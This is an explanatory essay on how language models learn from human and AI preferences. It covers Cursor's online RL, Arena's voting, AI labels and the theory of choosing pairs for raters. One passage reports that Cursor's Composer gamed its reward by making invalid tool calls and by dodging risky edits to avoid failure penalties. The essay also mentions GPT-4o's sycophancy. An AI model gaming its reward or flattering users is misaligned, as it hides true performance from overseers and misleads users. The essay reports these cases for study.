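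OpenAI kept using user feedback afterwards, but said it would change how it collected it and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good.

Using paid raters would not have removed the problem of flattery, because researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that the raters who produced the company's own comparisons sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a truthful one. A developer can, however, tell paid raters to mark flattery down, check whether they do, and retrain or replace those who don't, but no one can give ChatGPT's users such instructions.

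### Training on what users accept

The best-documented products that learn continually from their users are for programmers. One is Cursor, an AI code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

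Cursor turns acceptance into a reward. In the post's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model trained on this reward learns when to keep quiet as well as what to suggest. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

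The training method needs fresh data. It raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward, following

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the suggestion, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $J$ is the average reward. The average runs over suggestions from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. As soon as an update changes the weights, all the suggestions collected so far come from an older policy, and the formula no longer strictly applies to them. Cursor therefore sends each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next step, a cycle of one and a half to two hours. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had struggled to get careful labels from freelancers at that sort of pace. Cursor avoids the difficulty because its users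 react within seconds and have no reason to fake it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative change and traffic stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit to programmers was fewer interruptions.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interaction into reward signals, adjusts the model, and tests it before release. The gains over the earlier version were small. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

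Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It uses tool calls to do things like read files and run commands, and at first the system discarded examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed the share of edits falling and changed the reward.

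Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for broken code, but it's less convincing for faults that users enjoy, as OpenAI found out with GPT-4o.

None of this feedback is strictly a comparison. A programmer who rejects a suggestion has judged it against writing the code themselves, and the rejection doesn't show which of two suggestions they would have preferred. Cursor's engineers also point out that the company is unusual. Jain writes that most other language model providers "train on static datasets or use paid labelers" and release a new model only every few months. This is about the most direct statement from the industry on how common these practices are, but it gives no count and comes from a company explaining what makes it different. It also groups paid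 raters with fixed datasets, so it doesn't show which is more common.

Live users play a secondary role even at Cursor. Jackson and colleagues write that developers mainly train coding models in simulated programming environments. GitHub, whose Copilot offers a similar editing feature, trains dozens of candidate models a month and gives the most promising ones to a small share of users to see how often those users accept the suggestions. It also aims some of its training at problems that programmers report, but it describes training a series of separate candidates and using acceptance rates to choose between them.

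### Arena: a crowd that votes for free

Arena is a public website for comparing AI models. It started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site shows which models they were only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's main early paper, calls this method crowdsourced, which is true in the sense that a large and open group of people does the work. Arena doesn't pay these people, but they can use the models for free.

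Arena has collected far more comparisons than any paid campaign with published figures. It counted more than 3 million votes in April 2025. By the end of June 2026, it had more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, and more than 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months* by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos. That vote total is about 500 times the number of comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 campaign. These are the company's own figures, and they imply that most conversations end without a vote.

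Arena ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as it explains to its users. It gives each AI model one score, whereas a reward model scores every output. A vote for a gentle answer over a blunt one therefore counts as a win for the model that wrote the gentle one, and the ranking doesn't record the reason for the vote. A developer who wants to know what makes an answer good has to go back to the conversations.

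The choice of pairs reflects this purpose. The 2024 paper describes algorithms that pick pairs of models so that the ranking settles sooner, a kind of active selection applied to models rather than outputs. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, are simpler. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and top-ranked models appear more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and in at least 20% of battles both are public, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased one. Arena reweights the votes to stop uneven sampling from distorting the scores. In the standard form of this correction, if a pair came up twice as often as it would have under equal sampling, each vote on it counts half as much.

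Arena says it shows strong models more often partly for the sake of its users' experience. So the quality of the answers matters here too, even though users come expecting one of the two to be worse.

The best-known criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and colleagues published in April 2025. They objected that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best result, and they identified 27 such versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking.

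This could inflate a score through chance. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each would win half its battles in the long run. After 1,000 votes, the smallest number Arena accepts, a measured win rate typically differs from the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 27 measured rates will on average be about twice that far above the true rate, so that version will seem to win about 53% of its battles.

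Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. When they trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose by up to 112% in relative terms. If that carries over to the site, companies with more data can learn what Arena's voters like without making their models better at anything else.

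Arena replied that every provider was free to submit models for testing, and that one company's decision to submit more did not make the process unfair to the others. It also objected that the training result came from an automatic benchmark judged by a language model, with no human votes. In June 2025 LMArena repeated that it treated all models the same and published scores only for publicly available models.

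The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since equal rules can still favour a company that has 27 versions to test. The rules of April 2026 address the statistical complaint reasonably well. A model tested in private now carries a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough new votes after its release, and those votes correct for a score that was high by chance. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But companies may still test several versions privately, and new votes don't correct for a version that won because it suits the tastes of Arena's voters.

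The votes are used mainly to rank models, but some are also used for training. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it passes conversations to the provider to help improve the model, and it tells visitors in *How It Works* that developers receive some of their feedback. No company has published how much it trains on this material. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, traces Arena's annualized revenue of 100 million dollars to the evaluation service it sells to AI companies, which relies on unpaid voters.

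### Labels from AI models and checks by programs

AI models began to replace paid raters early. In December 2022, eight months after the paper on its Mechanical Turk campaign, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. The researchers gave a language model two replies and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply, and used its probabilities for the two options as the label. They used about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the total. The AI comparisons replaced the work that had required people to read harmful text.

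The following year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper by Harrison Lee and colleagues, suggested that AI comparisons can replace human ones with little loss of quality. The researchers trained one summarization policy on each kind of comparison. People preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to an ordinary supervised model 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI comparisons 71% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they favored neither. Short summaries of Reddit posts are fairly easy to judge, however, so this is weak evidence about how well AI comparisons would work for medical advice or long legal arguments.

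When the Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the model judge each pair four times with the answers in random order. They kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

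For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek mostly trained its models without preferences of any kind. A program checked whether the final answer was correct or whether the code passed its tests, and the result served as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each check costs very little, so a developer can run millions of them. The method works only where somebody can write such a check, so it cannot be used to judge whether a reply to a nervous speaker was kind enough.

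Nobody has published a figure for how much of the industry's post-training (everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text) now uses these methods. Lambert notes that there is no published figure even for the split between human and AI comparisons. The Anthropic and DeepSeek figures show that AI labels can supply more than half of a project's comparisons, or all of those behind one reward model, but they come from two companies that chose to publish and may not hold for other companies.

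### Sending some pairs to people and the rest to models

A developer can combine human and AI labels in one dataset. Lester James Miranda and colleagues studied such mixtures in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). They collected 10,000 pairs that both people and a language model had labelled, trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of label, and fitted a predictor of how well a reward model trained on a given mixture would perform. They then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on that mixture scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher on a standard benchmark than those trained on only one kind of label.

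Human labels helped most on pairs whose prompts were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. A possible explanation is that the AI label is already right on easy prompts, and people may be no more reliable than the model on very hard ones.

*RLTHF*, a 2025 paper by Yifei Xu and colleagues, starts with an AI labelling every comparison. A reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones that are likely to be wrong, and people correct them. On public comparison datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI, this method matched the results of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work.

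Both methods still need people who will answer whatever the developer sends them. They also depend much more on choosing the right questions than the older campaigns did, since a developer who buys 6,000 human answers instead of 100,000 can't use many of them on pairs that a model would have labelled correctly. AI labels may therefore make paid raters less common while making the choice of pairs to send them more important.

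### Where developers still pay, and how common it is

Some work is hard to get without paid annotators, including red-teaming and labelling for the first version of a new product. Companies also need human labels made without AI involvement to define what they mean by a good answer and to check an AI labeller. Specialist judgment is the clearest case for paying people, since few chatbot users could tell which of two tax opinions is sound, and those who could would have little reason to explain it for free.

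Companies are certainly paying such specialists. Sacra's investor report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* contrasts Arena's unpaid voters with the experts at Mercor, which recruits professionals at 60 to 200 dollars an hour to produce training data. Sacra puts Mercor's annualized revenue at about 2 billion dollars in June 2026, roughly 20 times Arena's. These figures are estimates, and revenue is a poor guide to the number of comparisons because the experts also write problems, model answers and grading rules. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that AI labels have replaced paid people.

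The claim's accuracy as a statement of frequency therefore depends on what one counts. If it covers every signal used to train language models after their initial training, it is probably false by 2026, at least for reasoning and coding models, where most of the signal comes from simulated environments and automatic checks. If it covers all human judgments of AI outputs, it is false by a wide margin, because Arena's votes alone outnumber those of every documented paid campaign, and ChatGPT and Tab also collect ratings and acceptances. However, those ratings and acceptances aren't comparisons, and Arena's votes are used mainly for ranking.

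The claim is strongest for developers who train on new human comparisons of outputs they chose themselves. Paid raters are the only well-documented source of those comparisons at scale, and no company has described a chat model trained mainly on its users' side-by-side choices. Paid crowds are therefore the normal way to buy new human comparisons. This is a much narrower claim than calling them the main setting for preference learning as a whole, because researchers who download a dataset and teams that use a model to label comparisons may well be more numerous.

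## Theory: which pair to ask about when raters are paid

A developer who can afford only a few thousand human answers has to choose which pairs of outputs to show. Researchers usually study this choice as a contextual dueling bandit, a mathematical model of learning from repeated comparisons. In this model, the best pair to show depends on whether the person answering also has to use the outputs, so the right rule for choosing pairs is different for paid raters and live users.

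### The contextual dueling bandit

"Bandit" here is slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, called arms, with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a dueling bandit, the gambler plays two arms at a time and finds out only which did better. A contextual bandit adds a situation that changes from round to round and affects which arm is best. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the arms are all the responses the model could write.

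In round $t$, a prompt $x_t$ arrives and the learner picks two responses, $y_t$ and $y_t'$. The rater makes a noisy choice between them that follows the Bradley-Terry model, with $r^*$ as the true but hidden score. The learner then adds the result to its data.

Liu and colleagues define the regret of a round as the best available score minus the mean score of the two responses shown:

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y_t^*) - \frac{r^*(x_t,y_t) + r^*(x_t,y_t')}{2}.$$

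If the best possible response scores 2.0 and the learner shows responses that score 2.0 and 1.0, the regret is 0.5. Regret reaches zero only when both responses are as good as the best one. A rater comparing them can then do no better than guess, so the answer teaches the learner very little. Researchers use regret to analyse methods on paper or in simulation, because the learner never sees the true scores needed to calculate it.

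### Two objectives

Over a budget of $T$ queries, a developer can try to keep either of two quantities small:

$$\text{cumulative regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t, \qquad \text{final-policy regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_T).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average true score of a policy's responses, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_T$ is the one the developer delivers. The developer should minimize cumulative regret when the comparisons come from live users, and final-policy regret when they come from a paid crowd. Bandit researchers call the second task best-arm identification.

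The two objectives conflict because a learner designed to show good responses soon stops trying doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues warn that it can keep showing a response it confidently rates as fairly good while a better one goes untested.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that can target either cumulative regret or final-policy regret. In each round it draws a reward function at random, trains a policy for it and compares that policy's behaviour with the previous policy's. The draws centre on the current reward estimate when the target is cumulative regret, and on zero when it is final-policy regret. With draws centred on zero, the choice of what to show raters depends only on the remaining uncertainty about the reward, not on the estimate. Cumulative regret may then grow in proportion to $T$, in which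 case the outputs shown never get better on average. The final policy still improves, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Whether a single algorithm can achieve both guarantees is an open question.

### Choosing the second response

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that handles both objectives by changing one line. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward models, based on the answers so far, then draws one model at random and acts as if it were correct. Early draws differ widely, so the learner tries many options. As answers accumulate, the draws become more similar and the learner's choices vary less.

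The first response is always the one that scores highest under a drawn reward model. For live users, the learner then draws again until it gets a reward model with a different favourite, and that favourite becomes the second response. Both responses are therefore ones that some plausible reward model considers the best. For a paid crowd, the learner instead picks the response whose result against the first is hardest to predict:

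$$y_t' = \arg\max_{b}\; \mathrm{Var}_r\big[\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t) - r(x_t,b)\big)\big].$$

The variance is taken across the plausible reward models, so it measures the same kind of disagreement that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to pick clips for raters to compare.

### An example with three responses

Take one prompt, three possible responses, and two reward models that are equally likely given the answers so far.

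| Response | Score under model 1 | Score under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.9 | −2.0 |

C might be a joke that is either charming or insulting. Suppose the learner draws model 1 first, so the first response is A.

Under the live-user rule, the learner keeps drawing models until it draws model 2, then adds B, the best response under model 2. Whichever model is right, the pair contains one response worth 2.0 and one worth 1.5. Their average is 1.75, so the regret is $2.0 - 1.75 = 0.25$.

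Under the crowd rule, the learner works out how likely A is to win against each candidate:

- Against B, the gap is 0.5 under model 1 and −0.5 under model 2. A wins with probability 0.622 or 0.378. Each is 0.122 away from the mean of 0.5, and the variance is $0.122^2 \approx 0.015$.
- Against C, the gap is 0.1 or 3.5. A wins with probability 0.525 or 0.971. Each is 0.223 away from the mean of 0.748, and the variance is $0.223^2 \approx 0.050$.

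The learner therefore adds C. The regret is $2.0 - 1.95 = 0.05$ if model 1 is right and $2.0 - (-0.25) = 2.25$ if model 2 is right, an average of 1.15. That is more than four times the regret of showing B.

In return, the rater's answer is more useful. C is never the best response, so the developer has to deliver either A or B. After a comparison of A with B, the sensible choice is the winner, which is the better response 62% of the time. After a comparison of A with C, the sensible choice is less obvious. If A wins, model 2 becomes more likely, because it gave A a 97% chance and model 1 only 52%, so the developer should deliver B. If C wins, model 1 is almost certainly right and the developer should deliver A. This is correct with probability

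$$\tfrac12 (1 - 0.525) + \tfrac12 (0.971) \approx 0.72.$$

So the rater's answer makes the choice between A and B more reliable, even though the rater doesn't see B. Delivering the wrong response incurs a regret of 0.5, so the expected final-policy regret falls from 0.25 before the question to 0.19 with the live-user rule and 0.14 with the crowd rule.

The extra 0.90 of regret during the question doesn't matter when a paid rater reads the pair. With live users, later improvements could still outweigh it. If the developer could ask only once, and the answer reduced regret by 0.05 on each later response, those reductions would offset the extra regret after about 18 responses. Thompson sampling doesn't account for these later reductions when choosing a pair.

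The crowd rule isn't optimal even here. A comparison of B with C has a variance of 0.084 and would identify the better of A and B 79% of the time, at the same average regret of 1.15. A rule that picked both responses for uncertainty would choose that pair. That rule is clearly better with only three responses, but a language model can write a vast number of mediocre responses, and a learner could spend its whole budget ranking them against each other. Choosing the first response for its quality keeps the comparisons close to responses the developer might deliver. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in simulation.

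The algorithm can't run on a real language model as written, because nobody can compute a distribution over all neural reward models or search all possible texts. Liu and colleagues replace the distribution with an ensemble, a set of small networks that share a frozen language model and start from different random weights. They draw a reward model by picking one network at random. They replace the search with a few candidate responses sampled from the current policy, so the rule can choose only from what the policy already tends to generate. Experiments support the rule, but Liu and colleagues don't prove a bound on how many queries it needs.

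### Choosing the prompt as well

Proofs about query budgets need stronger assumptions, usually that the score is linear, $r^*(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta^*$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. This assumption fits a reward model in which a frozen language model supplies the features and only the last layer is trained, but not a network that learns new features during training.

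The bounds also contain a constant that depends on the largest gap $g$ allowed between two scores:

$$\kappa = \max \frac{1}{\sigma'} = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}.$$

For a largest gap of 5 it is about 150, and for a gap of 10 about 22,000. It grows with the gap because when a response wins 99.9% of the time, we learn almost nothing about how far ahead it is.

Liu and colleagues take prompts as they come, but a developer with paid raters can choose those too. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, send raters the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty

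$$b_t(x,y,y') = \sqrt{\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)^\top H_t^{-1} \big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)},$$

where the matrix $H_t$ records which directions in feature space earlier queries have covered. A pair that differs in some way that raters have hardly judged gets a high value. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, the shortfall of the delivered policy is at most proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, leaving out logarithms and the size of the weights.

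Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap that doesn't shrink. For example, a learner might have 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and a budget of 100 queries. On 9,999 ordinary prompts, the better response is stronger in feature 1 and equal in feature 2. On one odd prompt, it is weaker in feature 1 but much stronger in feature 2. Raters care about both features, and the better response leads by 9.2 points on every prompt. With a probability of at least 98%, a random sample misses the odd prompt and raters pick the better response all 100 times. The learner then concludes that only feature 1 matters, so on the odd prompt it chooses the response that is 9.2 points worse.

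The proof is correct, but the result judges a policy only by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the shortfall is about 0.0009, which no user would notice. Developers should worry about the worst case if an occasional prompt is a medical emergency, but can probably ignore it otherwise.

The two theorems also don't show that active selection wins on the same problem with the same budget. The construction requires such large gaps that $\kappa$ is about 100 million. With 100 queries, $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ is then about 1,000, so the upper bound is too large to be informative about a gap of 9.2. Selection by uncertainty would reach the odd prompt by its second query and probably do well, but that follows from the example, not from the bound.

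An earlier algorithm, from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), chooses responses differently. It picks the prompt where the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable value are furthest apart, then compares the response with the highest optimistic estimate to a random one. Each comparison directly samples the first response's Borda score, the probability that it beats a random response. The best response also has the highest Borda score, so the learner can search for it as if each comparison were an ordinary rating of the first response.

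This gives a worst-prompt shortfall of about $d \log T/\sqrt{T}$ in the linear case. The proof requires both the reward and the Borda score to be smooth functions of the same features, within a known bound. Das and colleagues object that this condition generally fails under Bradley-Terry, because the logistic function makes the Borda score a nonlinear function of the reward.

They also point out that random opponents waste queries. A response that is 5 points better than its opponent wins 99.3% of the time, so the result carries about 0.06 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even contest. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge a more basic version of the problem, which is that a random string of tokens is obviously not language, so no rater needs to be paid to reject it. For language models, they dropped the random opponent and built a different selection rule on DPO, but their theorem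 doesn't directly apply to that rule.

### Exploring before buying any labels

Choosing each query after seeing the last answer keeps raters waiting while the learner computes the next one. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by finishing all the exploration before asking raters for comparisons. It studies systems that act over many steps in an unfamiliar environment, such as robots.

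The learner first explores the environment without any human input. It then looks for pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that the pairs chosen so far don't cover, runs them and records the results. Once it has made all the recordings, raters compare them in parallel. The developer fits a reward function to the answers and trains the final policy on it. The recordings don't depend on what raters want, so a developer could reuse them to teach several tasks.

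To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the number of human labels has to grow like

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|\,d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for an earlier method that asked for a label after every trial. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states the environment can be in and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a largest gap of 5, the extra term is 200 million and the shared term about 9 million. These are terms in a scaling law, not forecasts of a bill, but they show where the saving comes from. People no longer have to label trials whose only purpose was to find out how the environment works.

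That advantage mostly disappears for a chatbot. When a language model adds a word, the new state is the old text plus that word, so there is no environment to discover. The timetable, in which raters work through a finished list, still carries over.

The constant $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest total reward, which makes it a serious obstacle for long tasks. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by having raters compare single actions instead of whole recordings, because one action usually changes the outcome by much less. But the rater then has to judge each action by how things would go if the system acted perfectly afterward, which a chess master might be able to do but a contractor would probably find difficult.

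The method saves labels, but it requires finding the most different pair of policies, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note is computationally intractable in general.

### How optimism can get stuck

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. By trying it, the learner either gets a good result or learns that the option is bad. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this reasoning can fail when feedback comes as comparisons.

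They analyse VPO, an algorithm that favours reward models that promise a large improvement over some baseline, then samples both responses from the resulting policy. Suppose the baseline is response $a_0$, which is worth 1, and responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ are worth 0. If the first query happens to compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, the result doesn't show how either compares with $a_0$, so the learner optimistically favours both. It therefore keeps comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$, instead of comparing either with $a_0$, which would reduce the uncertainty.

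The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point below the best for up to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is about 240 million queries. This hurts a developer with paid raters as much as one with live users, because the policy is poor whenever the developer might stop and deliver it.

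Li and Yan show that the obvious fix, comparing each new response with one from the original model, can also fail. If the original model nearly always produces a terrible response, two good candidates both beat it almost every time, and the learner can't determine which is better. The guaranteed loss in their second example is only 0.01, but it can also last for exponentially many queries.

Their solution is to use a baseline that improves during training. Each query compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the learner measures uncertainty relative to the previous policy. The cumulative regret then grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for the small values of $\beta$ that developers use, and the bound has no exponential term. But the proof covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and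 the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses, so it gives no practical guarantee for free text.

The variance rule of Liu and colleagues should avoid the first trap. If the first response is $a_1$ and its comparison with $a_0$ is the most uncertain, the rule selects $a_0$ as the opponent. Their practical version can select $a_0$ only if the policy generates it as a candidate, and in VPO's case the policy has almost stopped generating it.

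### Settled pairs and close ones

All of these bounds describe the hardest problem that fits the assumptions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a bound that depends on the specific problem, which Zhao and Jun believe is the first such bound for this setting. Their learner has a fixed pool of unlabeled pairs and must determine the better response in each.

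Their criticism of earlier methods is that uncertainty about the size of a gap doesn't matter once its sign is clear. Suppose the learner estimates the gap in one pair at 3, give or take 2, and in another at 0.1, give or take 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, so a rule based on uncertainty alone asks about that pair. But its gap lies between 1 and 5, so the winner is already known, whereas the other gap could be on either side of zero. Zhao and Jun ask about the pair with the largest value of

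$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|,$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

The new rule can save many labels. Take $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. A rule that equalizes uncertainty needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it brings every pair to the precision that only the close one requires. The new rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the new rule needs roughly 200 labels and the equalizing rule 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

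That result is for a simple greedy rule on one constructed problem. The general bound is for a more complicated algorithm, and its main term matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant if no gap is too large. However, after choosing its queries adaptively, the algorithm has to send all of them to raters a second time and fit the final model only to the new answers, because the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for queries whose choice depended on earlier answers. A developer on a budget would be reluctant to pay raters twice for the same queries.

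Researchers also disagree about the goal. Das and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues want the delivered policy to choose a good response. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also know which of the second- and third-best responses is better. This is partly right for training a policy, since the policy learns from scores for many kinds of response. But settling a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels, while choosing the wrong response loses only 0.01. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the trained policy. Until that is known, their bound is better evidence about how to rank a pool of pairs than about how to train a chatbot.

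### Batches for slow raters

Most of this theory assumes that the learner gets each answer before it chooses the next question. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that this works badly with people. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found in their theoretical analysis that a developer loses very little by asking in batches instead, as long as the batches end at the right moments.

Their method relies on a convenient property of linear models. The learner can track how much it stands to learn with a matrix

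$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $z_s$ is the difference in features between the two outputs of pair $s$. The determinant of $V$ grows as the pairs cover more directions. The labels don't appear in the formula, so the learner can calculate the value of a whole batch before any rater has seen it.

The learner collects pairs without requesting labels until the determinant has grown by a factor of $1 + C$. To choose which pairs to send to raters, it repeatedly adds the one with the highest remaining uncertainty and updates $V$ as if the label had arrived. It stops once the selection covers as much as labelling every pair would have. This process skips near-duplicates, because once one of them is selected, the others add little. The batch version of Das and colleagues instead takes the pairs that are most uncertain at the start of the batch without updating in between, so it can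 fill the batch with similar questions.

The number of batches is at most

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)} \log\left(1 + \frac{T (L H_\gamma)^2}{\lambda d}\right),$$

where $L$ limits the size of the features and $H_\gamma$ is the effective length of the task. The bound on cumulative regret gets worse by a factor of only $\sqrt{1+C}$. With 10 features, $C = 1$, 100,000 rounds and the other constants set to 1, the learner stops for answers at most 133 times, and the regret bound rises by about 41%.

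The dependence on $d$ is less encouraging, because a frozen language model typically supplies thousands of features. With 4,000 features and the same budget, the formula allows about 19,000 batches averaging roughly five pairs, which does little to make scheduling raters easier. The first few batches may contain only a pair or two, because nearly every pair covers a new direction at the start.

Developers have used far fewer rounds than this. Meta, for example, used 14 for Llama 2. The theorem shows only that its number of batches is sufficient, so 14 may have been enough. It also concerns cumulative regret, whereas a company paying raters cares about the final policy.

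Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with preferences calculated from the task's true reward. The method did about as well as training on the true reward, and choosing within batches cut the number of queries considerably. No human took part, so the experiment shows that the method runs and saves queries on an easy task, but not how well it works with slow or careless raters.

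### Do bad outputs cost nothing to show?

The case for final-policy regret assumes, as Liu and colleagues state in passing, that with hired annotators "low-quality but exploratory responses are safe to try". This is a reasonable approximation for a clumsy summary or a wrong answer about geography, because the rater reads it, picks the other response and moves on.

Harmful content is different because raters have to read it, which is why Anthropic warned its workers about upsetting content in 2022. A score records an insulting joke and a graphic threat simply as two low numbers, and final-policy regret counts neither because neither reaches a user.

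The details of a selection rule affect how much harmful content it selects. If the earlier example also included a vicious response D, with a score of −6 under model 1 and −3 under model 2, A would beat D with a probability of 0.9997 or 0.989. The variance of the predicted preference would be about 0.00003, so the crowd rule would not select D. A rule based on uncertainty about the gap itself would choose D over C, because the gap between A and D is either 8 or 4.5, a slightly wider spread than the 0.1 or 3.5 between A and C. A rater would then have to read a vicious response just to measure more exactly how bad it is. The variance rule and the rule of Zhao and Jun both avoid that, but neither helps at the beginning, when the reward models haven't yet learned that such responses are bad.

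A developer can filter the candidate responses before choosing among them, and the mathematics still holds for the shorter list. But the reward model then learns nothing from people about the responses the filter removes. Labels from AI models can fill some of that gap, as they did in Anthropic's later work on harmlessness.

The theory assumes that every query costs the same, but a developer who pays raters by the hour pays more for slow queries. In the example, comparing A with C reduces the expected final-policy regret by 0.11 and comparing A with B reduces it by 0.06. If the comparison with C took more than about 1.8 times as long, the comparison with B would reduce regret more per dollar, at least for a single query. Either comparison could be the slower one in practice, since a rater may dismiss an obvious failure at a glance but need several minutes to assess a long response that is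 subtly wrong. Selection rules could divide the expected benefit of each query by the time it is likely to take, which would be a fairly simple change for a developer who records how long raters spend on each pair.

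## Theory: what a fixed dataset cannot supply

A developer who can request new answers can fill a gap in the data by asking about it. More labels of the same kind don't fill a gap in a fixed dataset, so the dataset's value depends heavily on how well it covers what the best policy would write.

### A good response that hardly ever appears

Suppose the starting model writes the best kind of response once in 1,000 samples. A random pair of samples contains it with probability $1 - 0.999^2$, or about one in 500. In a fixed dataset of 10,000 such pairs, each for a different prompt, raters see the best kind of response about 20 times.

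A developer with a paid crowd can generate sixteen candidates for each prompt and send raters two of them. The probability that at least one of the sixteen is of the best kind is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about one in 63, so such a candidate is available for roughly 160 of the 10,000 prompts without requiring more labels. But raters see it only if the selection rule picks it. If the rule picks two of the sixteen at random, the chance that raters see a candidate of the best kind is about one in 500, the same as if only two had been generated.

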